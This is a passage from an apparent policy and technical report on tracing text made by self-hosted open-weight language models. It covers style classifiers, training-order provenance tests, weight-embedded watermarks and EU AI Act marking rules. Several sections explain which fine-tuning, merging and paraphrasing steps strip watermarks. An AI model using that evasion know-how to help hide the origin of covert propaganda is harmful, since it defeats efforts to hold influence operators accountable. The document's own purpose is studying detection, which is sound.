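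Ko and colleagues then tested the system on models with no confirmed teacher. It attributed 85% of the texts by GLM-5.2 and 85% of those by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 91% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. An unadapted language model explained almost none of these texts as well as the closest of the three families did, compared with 68% and 75% of the texts by two models with no reported link to those families. The resemblance does not prove distillation, but the cause hardly matters to an investigator. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the July break-in. Someone who found a text from that installation and judged it by its style would probably take it to Anthropic, which would have no record of it.

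Provider logs can correct some of these mistakes. OpenAI's logs, for example, ruled out the company as the source of the Burke Institute's articles but did not identify the model that wrote them.

A distilled model copies its teacher's style imperfectly. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers, and classifiers trained on text from both told the members of each pair apart 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. To use such differences, an investigator needs samples from both the distilled model and its teacher.

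### Traces of the order of training

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces of a model's training order in text, because these are harder to imitate than style. Developers usually shuffle their training data before feeding it to a model in batches, and the model remembers the later batches slightly better. That random order cannot have influenced an unrelated writer, so a text that reflects it is evidence that the model, or one derived from it, produced the text.

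The simpler of their two text-only tests has four steps:

1. The model's developer supplies the training data in the order the model saw it.
2. The investigator looks for strings of eight tokens that appear in both the suspect text and the training data, and counts the matches for each batch.
3. The investigator measures how strongly the counts rise from the early batches to the late ones.
4. The investigator compares this result with the results for randomly shuffled orders. If none of 999 shuffled orders scores as high as the real one, the p-value, which is the chance of such a strong result from an unrelated text, is 1 in 1,000.

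This gives the investigator a false-positive rate that follows from the shuffling itself, which a style classifier cannot offer.

The difficulty is that the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the amount at several hundred thousand tokens, and their main results suggest even more. With 640,000 tokens from Pythia, an open model whose training order is public, the median p-value was 0.30, which is no evidence. It fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. A campaign that posted a thousand 50-token comments a day would take about 26 days to write 1.28 million tokens, and the investigator would have to find every comment. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider the test impractical for short texts such as social media posts, and suggest using it to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a given model.

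To imitate fine-tuning, the researchers continued Pythia's original training. After 10% more training, a test on 19.2 million tokens gave a median p-value of 0.044, and after 43% more it gave 0.29. Most fine-tuning is far shorter than that, but the researchers did not run this test on actual fine-tuned models because of the cost.

Their second test needs much less text and much more computing. The developer goes back to a copy of the model saved shortly before the end of training and repeats the last stretch several times, each time with the same data in a new order. The investigator then calculates how probable the suspect text is under the original model and under each retrained copy. If $L_0$ is the log-probability under the original, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the copies, the score is

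$$z = \frac{L_0 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A high score means the text fits the original order of training unusually well. With very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried a version of the test on OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Copies of this model already existed that had seen the data in a different order during the final stretch of training. With 640 tokens, about as much as thirteen short comments, the median p-value was 0.0014. The results varied widely, partly because there were only two copies to compare, and a quarter of the trials gave a p-value of 0.06 or more.

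Fine-tuning weakens this test too. In the small-model experiments, fine-tuning the model on 5,000 stories, 1% of the number used in its original training, was enough to make the test fail even when the investigator had 32,000 tokens. For OLMo 2, 1% of the training data is about 50 billion tokens, far more than a typical operator would use. But the OLMo experiment used unmodified models, so it is not known whether the limit rises in proportion to the training data.

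Both tests also depend on the developer's cooperation. Many developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret, partly for copyright and competitive reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, or run the tests privately. An investigator who suspected a Qwen model would have to ask Alibaba to do one of these, and would have to trust the result if Alibaba ran the test itself.

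### One family, many copies

A positive result from either test would point to the original training run, but any model derived from that run could have produced the text. Style also identifies a model's family more reliably than the exact model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier named the right family for 80.4% of single outputs but the right model for only 49.6%. Sun and colleagues told four sizes of one Qwen generation apart with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. When Modarres and colleagues compared versions fine-tuned at neighbouring strengths, average accuracy was between 51% and 57%, against 50% for guessing.

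Those classifiers had samples from every version, which an investigator looking for a private copy would not have. Even an investigator who can run the models cannot always identify the base. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models ranked as most likely to come next. For five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method ranked the true base first once and a close relative first in the other four cases. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-written code, requires identifying the model's family because identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows.

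An investigator with a large body of text may be able to tell that it probably came from a Qwen model, if Qwen is among the candidates and nobody has trained the model to write like another. But thousands of people may have copies of the same Qwen model, and unmodified copies run with the same settings produce text with the same statistical pattern, so no amount of text can show whose copy produced it. A private fine-tune may produce distinctive patterns, but the investigator needs other text known to come from that version to recognise them.

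## The view that watermarks can be built into the weights

Fine-tuning can erase a model's style, and thousands of copies of the same model share it. The technical reply is that developers can choose a pattern themselves and put it in the weights, rather than rely on habits the model happened to pick up. This is called a weight-embedded watermark, and it leaves the user no separate software to switch off. In the earlier notation, the developer publishes altered weights $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$, and any program that samples tokens from $p_{\theta'}$ produces marked text. An operator who self-hosted the model would mark every post without meaning to.

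### Training a model to imitate a watermarked one

The most direct method starts from a model that already has green-list software attached. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, used one copy of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a teacher and a second copy as the student. The teacher's software adds the green-list bonus as usual. The student has no such software, and training adjusts its weights until its own probabilities match the teacher's marked ones. For a training text $x$, the quantity to minimise is

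$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big( f\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, \xi\big) \;\Big\|\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \Big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. In the earlier example, the bonus raised a green word from 40% to about 83%. A fully trained student gives that word about 83% without any bonus.

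Another version needs only text from the teacher, which generates 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each. The student trains on these samples as it would on any other text. This takes more computing, but it works even if the two models divide text into tokens differently. With either version, the detector counts green tokens as before, and its error rates have the same statistical basis.

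The student models learned strong watermarks well, with a median p-value below 0.0001 on 200-token texts, but learned subtler ones less reliably. Gu and colleagues also found that further training on normal text removes the watermark.

Training on marked samples also makes forgery possible, because anyone who collects enough marked text from one company's model can train another model to produce the same mark. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a chat model and concluded that a watermark should be used to detect AI text but not to attribute it to a specific model. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor problem for open-weight models, because anyone can already make the released model write harmful text with a genuine mark. That is a good answer to a developer's worry about its reputation, but an investigator could still mistake a different model trained to carry the mark for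 the real one.

### Adding random numbers to the weights

Two other methods require no training. In both, the developer adds random numbers to some of the weights and keeps a record of them as the key.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, add a watermark to the model's last layer. This layer computes a score for each token and can include a bias, a fixed number that is always added to that token's score. For each token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$ and add it to the bias. In any context, a token whose random number is +0.5 becomes about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose number is zero. To test a text, the detector adds up the random numbers for the distinct tokens in it. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly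 positive for marked text.

They tested this on two OPT models, which Meta released in 2022, with responses of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the detector caught at least 80% of watermarked texts when $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 or more. But the model favours the same tokens in every text, so someone who studies enough of its output can identify them.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add the random numbers to ordinary weights in a single layer inside the model. This favours no fixed set of words, so the detector has to work backwards from the text. It first computes the gradient, which describes how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more probable. If the random numbers $\xi$ helped to produce the text, they should tend to point the same way as the gradient. The score for a text $y$ written in response to a prompt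 $x$ is

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \rangle}{\sigma \, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random numbers.

Text written without the marked model cannot depend on $\xi$, so its score follows a standard normal distribution, whether the writer is a student, a novelist or another company's model. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% in every case. Block and colleagues cite false accusations against students as a reason to want this guarantee. But the detector needs the model's weights and considerable computation for each text, and Block and colleagues found the mark somewhat harder to detect than a green-list watermark applied during generation.

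### How OpenStamp works

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe a mark that also needs no retraining of the model but favours different words in different contexts. To choose the next token, a model first condenses the text so far into a hidden state $h_t$, a list of $d$ numbers. It then multiplies $h_t$ by an output matrix $U$, which has one row for each token, to get the scores. OpenStamp changes only this matrix:

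$$\tilde{U} = U + \Delta W, \qquad \text{scores} = \tilde{U}h_t = Uh_t + \Delta W h_t$$

The term $\Delta W h_t$ acts as the green-list bonus. The usual green list comes from scrambling the previous token with a key, which a matrix multiplication cannot reproduce. The developer therefore fixes a set of green lists in advance, 254 in the main tests, each with a random quarter of the vocabulary. The matrix only has to choose among them, which it does in three steps, written as $\Delta W = GSP$:

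1. The matrix $P$ rearranges the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Bakshi and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million samples to reproduce the similarities that a separate embedding model finds.
2. The matrix $S$ converts the result into 254 numbers, one for each list. To build it, they sorted hidden states into clusters, paired each cluster with a list, and fitted $S$ to give a number near 1 for the matching list and near 0 for the others.
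3. The matrix $G$ holds the lists. Its entry is $\delta$ where a token is on a list and zero where it is not, so multiplying by the 254 numbers gives each token its bonus.

In practice $S$ selects a mixture of lists. Suppose there were only three lists, $\delta$ were 1, and the numbers for a passage about football were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A token on the first and third lists would get a bonus of 0.8, which would multiply its probability relative to a token on no list by about 2.2. A token on the second list alone would get a bonus of 0.2. For a passage about tax law the numbers might be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the second list would matter most. Because the mixture depends on meaning, a paraphrase tends to get a mixture similar to the original's.

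The developer multiplies the three matrices together, adds the result to $U$ and publishes only the sum, so the model has no extra part to delete. An attacker could discard the output matrix and train a new one, but when Bakshi and colleagues tried this, the model was still nearly useless after 800 million tokens of training. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

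To test a text, the developer runs it through both versions of the model and compares the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio averaged over the $T$ tokens of the text, and the developer can compute it without knowing the prompt. Suppose again that two words are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that the mark adds a bonus of 1 to the second, raising its probability to 64.4%. The token contributes log(0.644/0.400), or about +0.48, if it is the second word and log(0.356/0.600), or about −0.52, if it is the first. Over many such choices, text from the marked model averages about +0.12 per token, and text from the original model averages about −0.12.

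On 200-token continuations of news articles by Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. At similar text quality, the method of Christ and colleagues detected about 87%, and GaussMark and the trained green list detected 45% to 55%. OpenStamp still detected 91% after another model paraphrased the texts. It also detected 92% of watermarked Python code at a stricter 0.1% false-positive rate, even though the predictable wording of code usually keeps watermarks from working.

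Much of this advantage comes from the detector. When Bakshi and colleagues used the log-likelihood ratio to score GaussMark's texts, detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 74% to 92%. Unlike GaussMark's own score, however, the ratio has no known distribution for unmarked text. Its typical value depends on who wrote the text, so there is no formula for the chance of a false accusation. The developer has to estimate that chance by testing samples of unmarked writing and assume that the disputed text resembles them.

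### What survives when users change the model

High detection rates on unmodified models are of limited use when so many people modify them. Gloaguen and colleagues use "durability" to mean how well a mark survives changes to the model, rather than edits to the text. They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, applied common modifications and had each version write 100 continuations of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of these continuations that the detector caught for the three earlier constructions. Some rows involve LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning.

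| Change to the marked model | Trained green list | Random bias in last layer | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4) | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50 | 93 | 68 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 51 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 24 | 48 |
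| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 23 | 29 |

These rates were measured with 5% false positives allowed, a looser standard than the usual 1%, so the last row is only modestly better than no mark. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method withstood all the common changes. Quantization does little harm to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text does the most harm because it teaches the model to write like unmarked text on every subject.

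The detector checked general prose even after the mathematics training, so the results overstate how well the mark survives. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested mathematical text from the same models, the mark was much weaker. Fine-tuning tends to erase a mark first in the kind of writing the user trained the model to produce.

Bakshi and colleagues found the same thing with OpenStamp. They tuned marked models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers used to teach models to respond to requests. Afterwards, OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B still detected 100% of news continuations but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. On Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, the figures were 99.8% and 45.4%. The random bias of Christ and colleagues did better on instruction answers, at 70.7% and 58.9%. Part of the drop may be due to answers being more predictable than news, rather than to lost marks.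 The test was also fairly gentle, because the tuning changed the model's inner layers but not the output matrix, where OpenStamp puts its mark. In a separate test that also tuned the output matrix, on web text, all the marks faded, though OpenStamp's lasted longest.

A method from August 2026 puts the mark in a less exposed place. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, secretly choose one expert in each of three layers and train only those to favour green tokens. Their detector runs the suspect text through the marked model to find the positions where a secret expert would have acted. It counts the green tokens, $H$, that come next and compares the count with what the unmarked original would be expected to produce:

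$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the total probability that the original model gives to green tokens at position $t$. A token that was almost certain to appear adds almost nothing to the score, even if it is green.

They tested eight models with up to 141 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and detected an average of 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. With 100 tokens, they detected about half. On the two models they tested with 4-bit quantization, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the detection rate stayed at 86% or higher. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on web text, it was 60.4% for OLMoE and 65.5% for DeepSeek. The same fine-tuning reduced the detection rate to 17–19% for a trained green list and 37–39% for a version of GaussMark.

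Those results are encouraging, but the amount of training in a step varies. Bakshi and colleagues' 2,500 steps on web text covered about 60 million tokens. The 1,000 steps in te Lintelo and colleagues' fine-tuning test covered at most about 4 million, if they kept the batches of eight texts they had used to insert the mark. They also used LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does.

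The mark also survived distillation. When a Llama model with no experts was trained on text from the marked models, the detector flagged about 80% of its output. An operator who distilled a marked model might therefore still leave traces of it. But a positive result could mean that the text came from the marked model, a modified copy, or a different model trained on its writing. Paraphrasing evaded the detector more effectively, cutting detection to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek.

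### Training a mark to survive merging

Merging a watermarked model with an unwatermarked one weakens the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In the paper's tests, merging a watermarked model in equal parts with the unwatermarked original cut GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%.

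Their remedy is to simulate merging while training the watermark into the model. At each training step, the method blends the current model with the unmarked original in a random proportion, measures how far the blend is from the marked teacher, and updates the current model to bring the blend closer. The developer then releases the unblended model. When Llama-3.1-8B was merged using SLERP, a method that moves between two sets of weights along an arc, this training raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, the mark was about as detectable as an ordinary trained green list, and the text was about as good. The training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, compared with four hours on four processors for the ordinary method.

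Many real merges combine several versions descended from the same release. If that release was watermarked, every version may carry some of the watermark, and merging them can restore part of what fine-tuning removed. But fine-tuning alone cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the subject or language of the new training, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere.

Putting the mark in earlier and training it for longer might help. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The mark survived fine-tuning much better when they taught the model a green list using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. The version that best survived fine-tuning on mathematics had seen only marked text since the start of its training. After 2,500 steps, the detector caught 91% of its texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 48% for the version with the short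 training. The version that best survived fine-tuning on web text had learned the mark after ordinary training, but after 2,500 steps the detector caught only 63% of its texts, compared with 47% for the short training. A large developer could afford more of this training than a university group can, but nobody knows whether the gains hold at that scale.

The same doubt applies to most of these results. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Te Lintelo and colleagues marked much larger models but ran their fine-tuning tests on two small ones. Larger models might store a mark more securely, or their more predictable choice of words might leave less room for one.

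### What the "unremovable" proof assumes

Christ and colleagues call their watermark unremovable and prove a theorem to that effect. The theorem covers a narrower kind of attacker than the tests above, in which 500 steps of fine-tuning cut the watermark's detection rate to 24%, so the two results are consistent.

The proof treats the biases of the last layer as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the $n$ tokens in the vocabulary. Marking the model moves the point a distance proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. To remove the mark, the attacker has to move the point back towards its original position, but sees only the new position, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions a guess at the direction is almost certain to be poor. The proof shows that a successful attacker has to move the point a distance of order $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$, nearly $\sqrt{n}$ times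 as far as the developer did, which ruins the model.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker's uncertainty about the original biases follows a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. In other words, having seen the marked model, the attacker has no clue about the direction of the original.
- The attacker changes only the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who could succeed by changing other weights could use the result to learn how to change the biases, but they leave a formal treatment to later work.
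- The attacker knows too little about high-quality text to train a good model independently. Without this assumption no watermark could be unremovable, since the attacker could ignore the marked model.
- The text contains enough different tokens, and the model had a real choice among several words at enough of them.

The first assumption fails for most current models. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, no prominent open-weight model has a bias in its last layer, so the developer would have to add one to hold the watermark. An attacker would then know that the original biases were zero and could delete the added bias. Fine-tuning violates the second assumption, because it changes weights throughout the model.

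In experiments that closely follow the theorem, Christ and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds more random noise to the biases without trying to learn anything about the original. When this noise was as large as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more. With stronger noise, the text became repetitive and its quality collapsed before the mark disappeared. They acknowledge that the theoretical advantage is smaller at realistic sizes. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, for example, a text needs about 125 different tokens before the proof gives a meaningful guarantee, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

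### Secrets, old models and missing error rates

Even a mark that survived every kind of fine-tuning would depend on the unmarked original staying secret. With OpenStamp, anyone who has both versions can subtract one output matrix from the other and recover $\Delta W$. With the secret experts, comparing the two sets of weights would show which experts the developer had changed. Anyone who has the original can also just run it instead of the marked version.

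All the experiments in this section used models whose original weights were already public, so they show how marks behave but don't stop anyone from using an unmarked model. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, have published marked versions of four popular models, but an operator can still download the originals. Because developers cannot recall weights that people have copied, marks could cover only future models whose unmarked weights never leak. Old models will lose much of their appeal as better ones appear, but they may remain good enough for a propaganda campaign that needs fifty-word comments.

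Developers would also have to choose to add the marks, and they have little incentive to do so. In te Lintelo and colleagues' tests, the mark raised perplexity by 14% on average and lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The developer ends up with a worse model while the benefit goes mostly to other people, and users who dislike the mark can switch to a competitor's unmarked model. Te Lintelo and colleagues designed their method for a company that wants to recognise text from its own stolen weights, which has a stronger incentive to add the mark. Legal pressure could change the incentives for open releases.

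Secrecy also affects who can run the test. Because the OpenStamp detector needs the original weights, Bakshi and colleagues suggest that developers offer detection as an online service. An investigator would then have to send the text to the developer and trust the reply, which is awkward if the developer is in a country suspected of running the operation. A green-list detector needs only the key, but anyone who has the key can forge the mark. Some newer methods do not work on text at all. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, verifies a mark by feeding specially encoded inputs to the suspect model, which an investigator who has only a campaign's posts cannot do.

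A missing error rate matters most when someone has to defend an accusation, because a detection threshold can easily mislead. Te Lintelo and colleagues first set a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of texts from the unmarked original model. For OLMoE, the same threshold flagged 4.7% of human texts and 4.5% of texts from an unmarked fine-tuned relative. They therefore set the final threshold using four kinds of unmarked text, which brought the rates back to about 1%. Even then, up to 5.5% of unmarked texts exceeded it when a model had always picked its most likely next word, and an investigator rarely knows which settings an operator used.

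A mark also identifies the release rather than the user, because every copy of the published weights has the same pattern unless the developer marks each recipient's copy separately.

### Catching careless users

Proponents can reply that a watermark is useful even if a determined attacker can remove it. Most people who self-host a model have no interest in removing a mark and may not know it exists. A mark that caught only careless users would still catch people whom no existing method can. Gloaguen and colleagues come close to this position when they judge marks mainly by whether they survive changes that users make for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a smaller computer.

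Some operators are careless. The makers of LameHug left the model's name in the malware, and members of a covert Chinese campaign asked ChatGPT to polish reports about their work. Such an operator might well download a popular model, quantize it and start posting, and the tests suggest a watermark would survive. Short comments would be a problem, since detection is poor at 100 tokens. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest combining several texts from the same source, which is possible once an investigator has linked the accounts in some other way.

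But careless users also change models, or use models that somebody else has changed. A person who wants a chatbot that writes good German may download a version that a stranger fine-tuned for that. In Scharff and colleagues' tests, that kind of training removed most of the watermark from German text, so the user would evade detection without intending to. For someone who does want to evade detection, using a model that never had a watermark is easier than fine-tuning one.

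## The view that law can require AI output to be marked

Supporters of legal requirements argue that developers now lack an incentive to mark AI output, and that a law can supply one by requiring marks from everyone at once. The European Union, California and China have all adopted such rules. Their effect on self-hosted models depends on who must apply the mark. Most of the duties fall on companies that offer a finished service, but someone who self-hosts a model runs it from a file of weights instead of using such a service.

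### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

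Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Article 50(4) requires deployers to put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine for breaking these rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

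The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain how the Commission reads the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts finished in June, sets out voluntary measures. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

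Under the Code, most files need both a watermark and signed metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, with the cutoff apparently at 200 tokens. If an operator had a model write fifty-token comments one at a time, a compliant company could leave them unmarked.

The EU designed the mark to show that content came from an AI, not to identify anyone. The European Commission's guidelines say that Article 50(2) concerns how content came about rather than who created it, and that marking and detection should not process information about the creator. The Code encourages companies to record the names of the system and its provider in metadata but does not require it. Logging is also optional, and the Code states that this measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts. In practice,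 a watermark may still identify the company, because only a detector with the right key responds to it.

### The line between a model and a system

Article 50 of the Act applies to AI systems, and a model by itself is not a system. According to Recital 97, a model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A file of weights on a download site has no interface and cannot produce text until someone loads it into a program.

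The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50, and paragraph 23 of the guidelines confirms that their providers must comply with it. In paragraph 24, however, the European Commission excludes free and open-source components that are not themselves systems, including models. Paragraph 27 encourages developers of such models to build in marking anyway, because this would help the companies that use them.

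Whether Article 50 requires a mark therefore depends on how the developer releases the weights. If it publishes them with a free chat program, it has released a system and must mark the output. If it publishes the weights alone, it has no obligations under Article 50, even though users can add a chat program in a few minutes. If it also runs the model on its own website, it must mark the text generated there, but not the text from downloaded copies.

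The Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, might also apply to some of these releases. Developers of such models must reduce the dangers they pose, and the Commission suggests in paragraph 27 that marking at the level of the model may, where appropriate, be one of the measures they take. Regulators could cite this suggestion to the developer of a very capable open-weight model, but it does not require the weights to carry a mark.

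Even the provider of a complete open-source system probably does not have to use a weight-embedded watermark. The guidelines do not require techniques that are still experimental or not yet available on the market, and most weight-embedded watermarks are research prototypes. The provider could instead include a generation-time watermark that is on by default, but it is unclear whether that would count as robust. The European Commission defines robustness as the ability to recognise marked content after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, but a user who switches off the watermark before generating anything never produces marked content.

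### One download and three users

Suppose Alibaba publishes the weights of a new Qwen model under an open-source licence, without a chat program. Publishing the weights this way does not legally require Alibaba to mark the model's output. An insurance company, a hobbyist and a covert operator each download the weights.

The insurer builds a chatbot for its customers in Spain under its own name, which makes it the provider of a new system. It has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, mark the chatbot's longer answers and make a detector available. If the weights already carried a suitable mark, the insurer could rely on it but would still have to show that the mark met the legal standard. Otherwise, it has to add watermarking to the software that samples the words. A national authority would normally supervise the insurer. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose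 provider also made the model.

This helps detection but complicates attribution. The watermark's key belongs to the insurer or to whoever supplied its marking software, so a positive result may lead to the insurer without revealing that the model was Qwen. An investigator with an anonymous text might have to try the detectors of hundreds of small providers. The requirement that marks be interoperable is supposed to prevent this, and the European Commission expects shared standards to replace company-specific detectors. Until those standards exist, each provider may use its own detector.

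The hobbyist runs the model at home and posts some of its output on social media. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, and the Commission applies this exemption even to someone who spreads deepfakes on social media. They can still break other laws, such as defamation law. The exemption does not excuse the system's provider, but here there may be no company in that role, because Alibaba published the model, other developers published the free program that runs it, and the hobbyist put the two together.

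The Act leaves the hobbyist's position unclear, because building a system for one's own use can also count as putting it into service. The guidelines illustrate this with a company or public authority that builds a chatbot in-house, not with a private person. A regulator is unlikely to pursue someone for failing to watermark text they generate for personal use. The hobbyist's position changes if the activity earns money regularly, which makes it professional, or if they offer the finished chatbot to others under their own name.

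The covert operator is a company that a client has hired to post political comments under invented names. This is professional activity, so the company is a deployer, and it is probably also a provider because it assembled its own system. Even if it is outside the EU, the law applies if it intends Europeans to read the posts. It might argue that an anonymous comment isn't meant to inform the public and so needs no visible label, but it could hardly avoid the label by claiming to have taken editorial responsibility. On paper, its legal duties are at least as extensive as the insurer's.

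In practice the operator will add no mark or label, and an authority cannot fine a company it has not identified. The duty therefore becomes enforceable only after someone has attributed the output by other means. If the operator is a government agency, it may have no legal duty at all, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

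An operator who uses a hosting company may also get unmarked text. A host that offers a chat application under its own name is plainly a provider, but one that sells programmers direct access to a model is harder to classify, because the Commission considers that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The duty to mark output may then fall on the customer who builds something with the model, who in this case is the operator.

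### Output that the Act leaves unmarked

Even a company that follows the law does not have to mark every kind of output. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code, reasoning that Article 50(2) is meant to prevent people from being deceived and that code is for computers to run. They also exclude comments that form an integral part of the code. Anthropic puts Claude's watermark mostly in places like those comments, so it does more here than the Commission's reading requires.

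The guidelines also exclude messages that pass only between machines, and actions that no human is meant to see, such as a web request. These exclusions cover most of what an AI produces during a cyberattack. The commands that a hosted Qwen model returned to LameHug would have needed no mark, and neither would the ransomware code that gpt-oss-20b wrote for PromptLock. If a company ran an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face on a fully compliant service, its thousands of recorded actions could contain no watermark. These exclusions would not cover a ransom note, because a person reads it.

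AI translation is another gap, because the European Commission treats it as standard editing, which needs no mark, unlike summaries and substantial rewrites. Under this reading, the provider of whatever tool produced the apparent machine translations on the Burke Institute's website would have had no duty to mark them.

### How the Code treats open weights

The Code's first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models encode a mark in the weights during training, so that companies building on the model would inherit it. The final text is more general. It says that signatories that provide models "are encouraged" to implement model-level watermarking and to help other companies integrate it. The Code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" for purely voluntary ones, so a company can sign it and publish unmarked weights without breaking a commitment.

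The drafters had limited power to require more. As the European Commission points out, the Code cannot impose obligations beyond those in the Act, and the Act's duty applies to systems. A binding rule on weights would have needed new legislation.

The final Code also makes a concession on tampering for open-source systems and models. Signatories must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, normally in their terms of use, but for open source a note in the documentation that describes leaving the marks in place as best practice is enough. An open-source licence typically lets people change the software as they like, so a binding prohibition could conflict with it. The prohibition matters little for plain text because it covers metadata and not watermarks.

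The Code also allows for the difficulty of keeping secrets on a user's computer. Signatories must protect the keys they use to sign metadata, except where the setting makes this impossible, such as in local deployment. Anyone who extracted a key from a user's computer could sign false metadata.

The Code offers no substitute for missing marks. It allows companies to add forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in content that has lost its marks, but its drafters judged these too immature to meet the Act's standard. It also allows companies to restrict their text watermark detectors to verified experts for now, because the results can mislead. This is partly why Anthropic can keep its detector from the general public and still follow the Code.

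By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers. The signatories listed in European Commission (2026) include Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all published open-weight models. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed, but it is not one of the main developers of open-weight models.

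The absence of the Chinese developers matters less than it might seem, because a company that has not signed still has to mark the output of any chatbot it offers in the EU, and the European Commission requires it to show that its own method is adequate. Meta's signature does not in itself mean that Meta will mark the weights it publishes, because applying the Code to a model released separately from any system is voluntary. The public list does not show which developers have chosen to do so.

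### California's rules for licences and download sites

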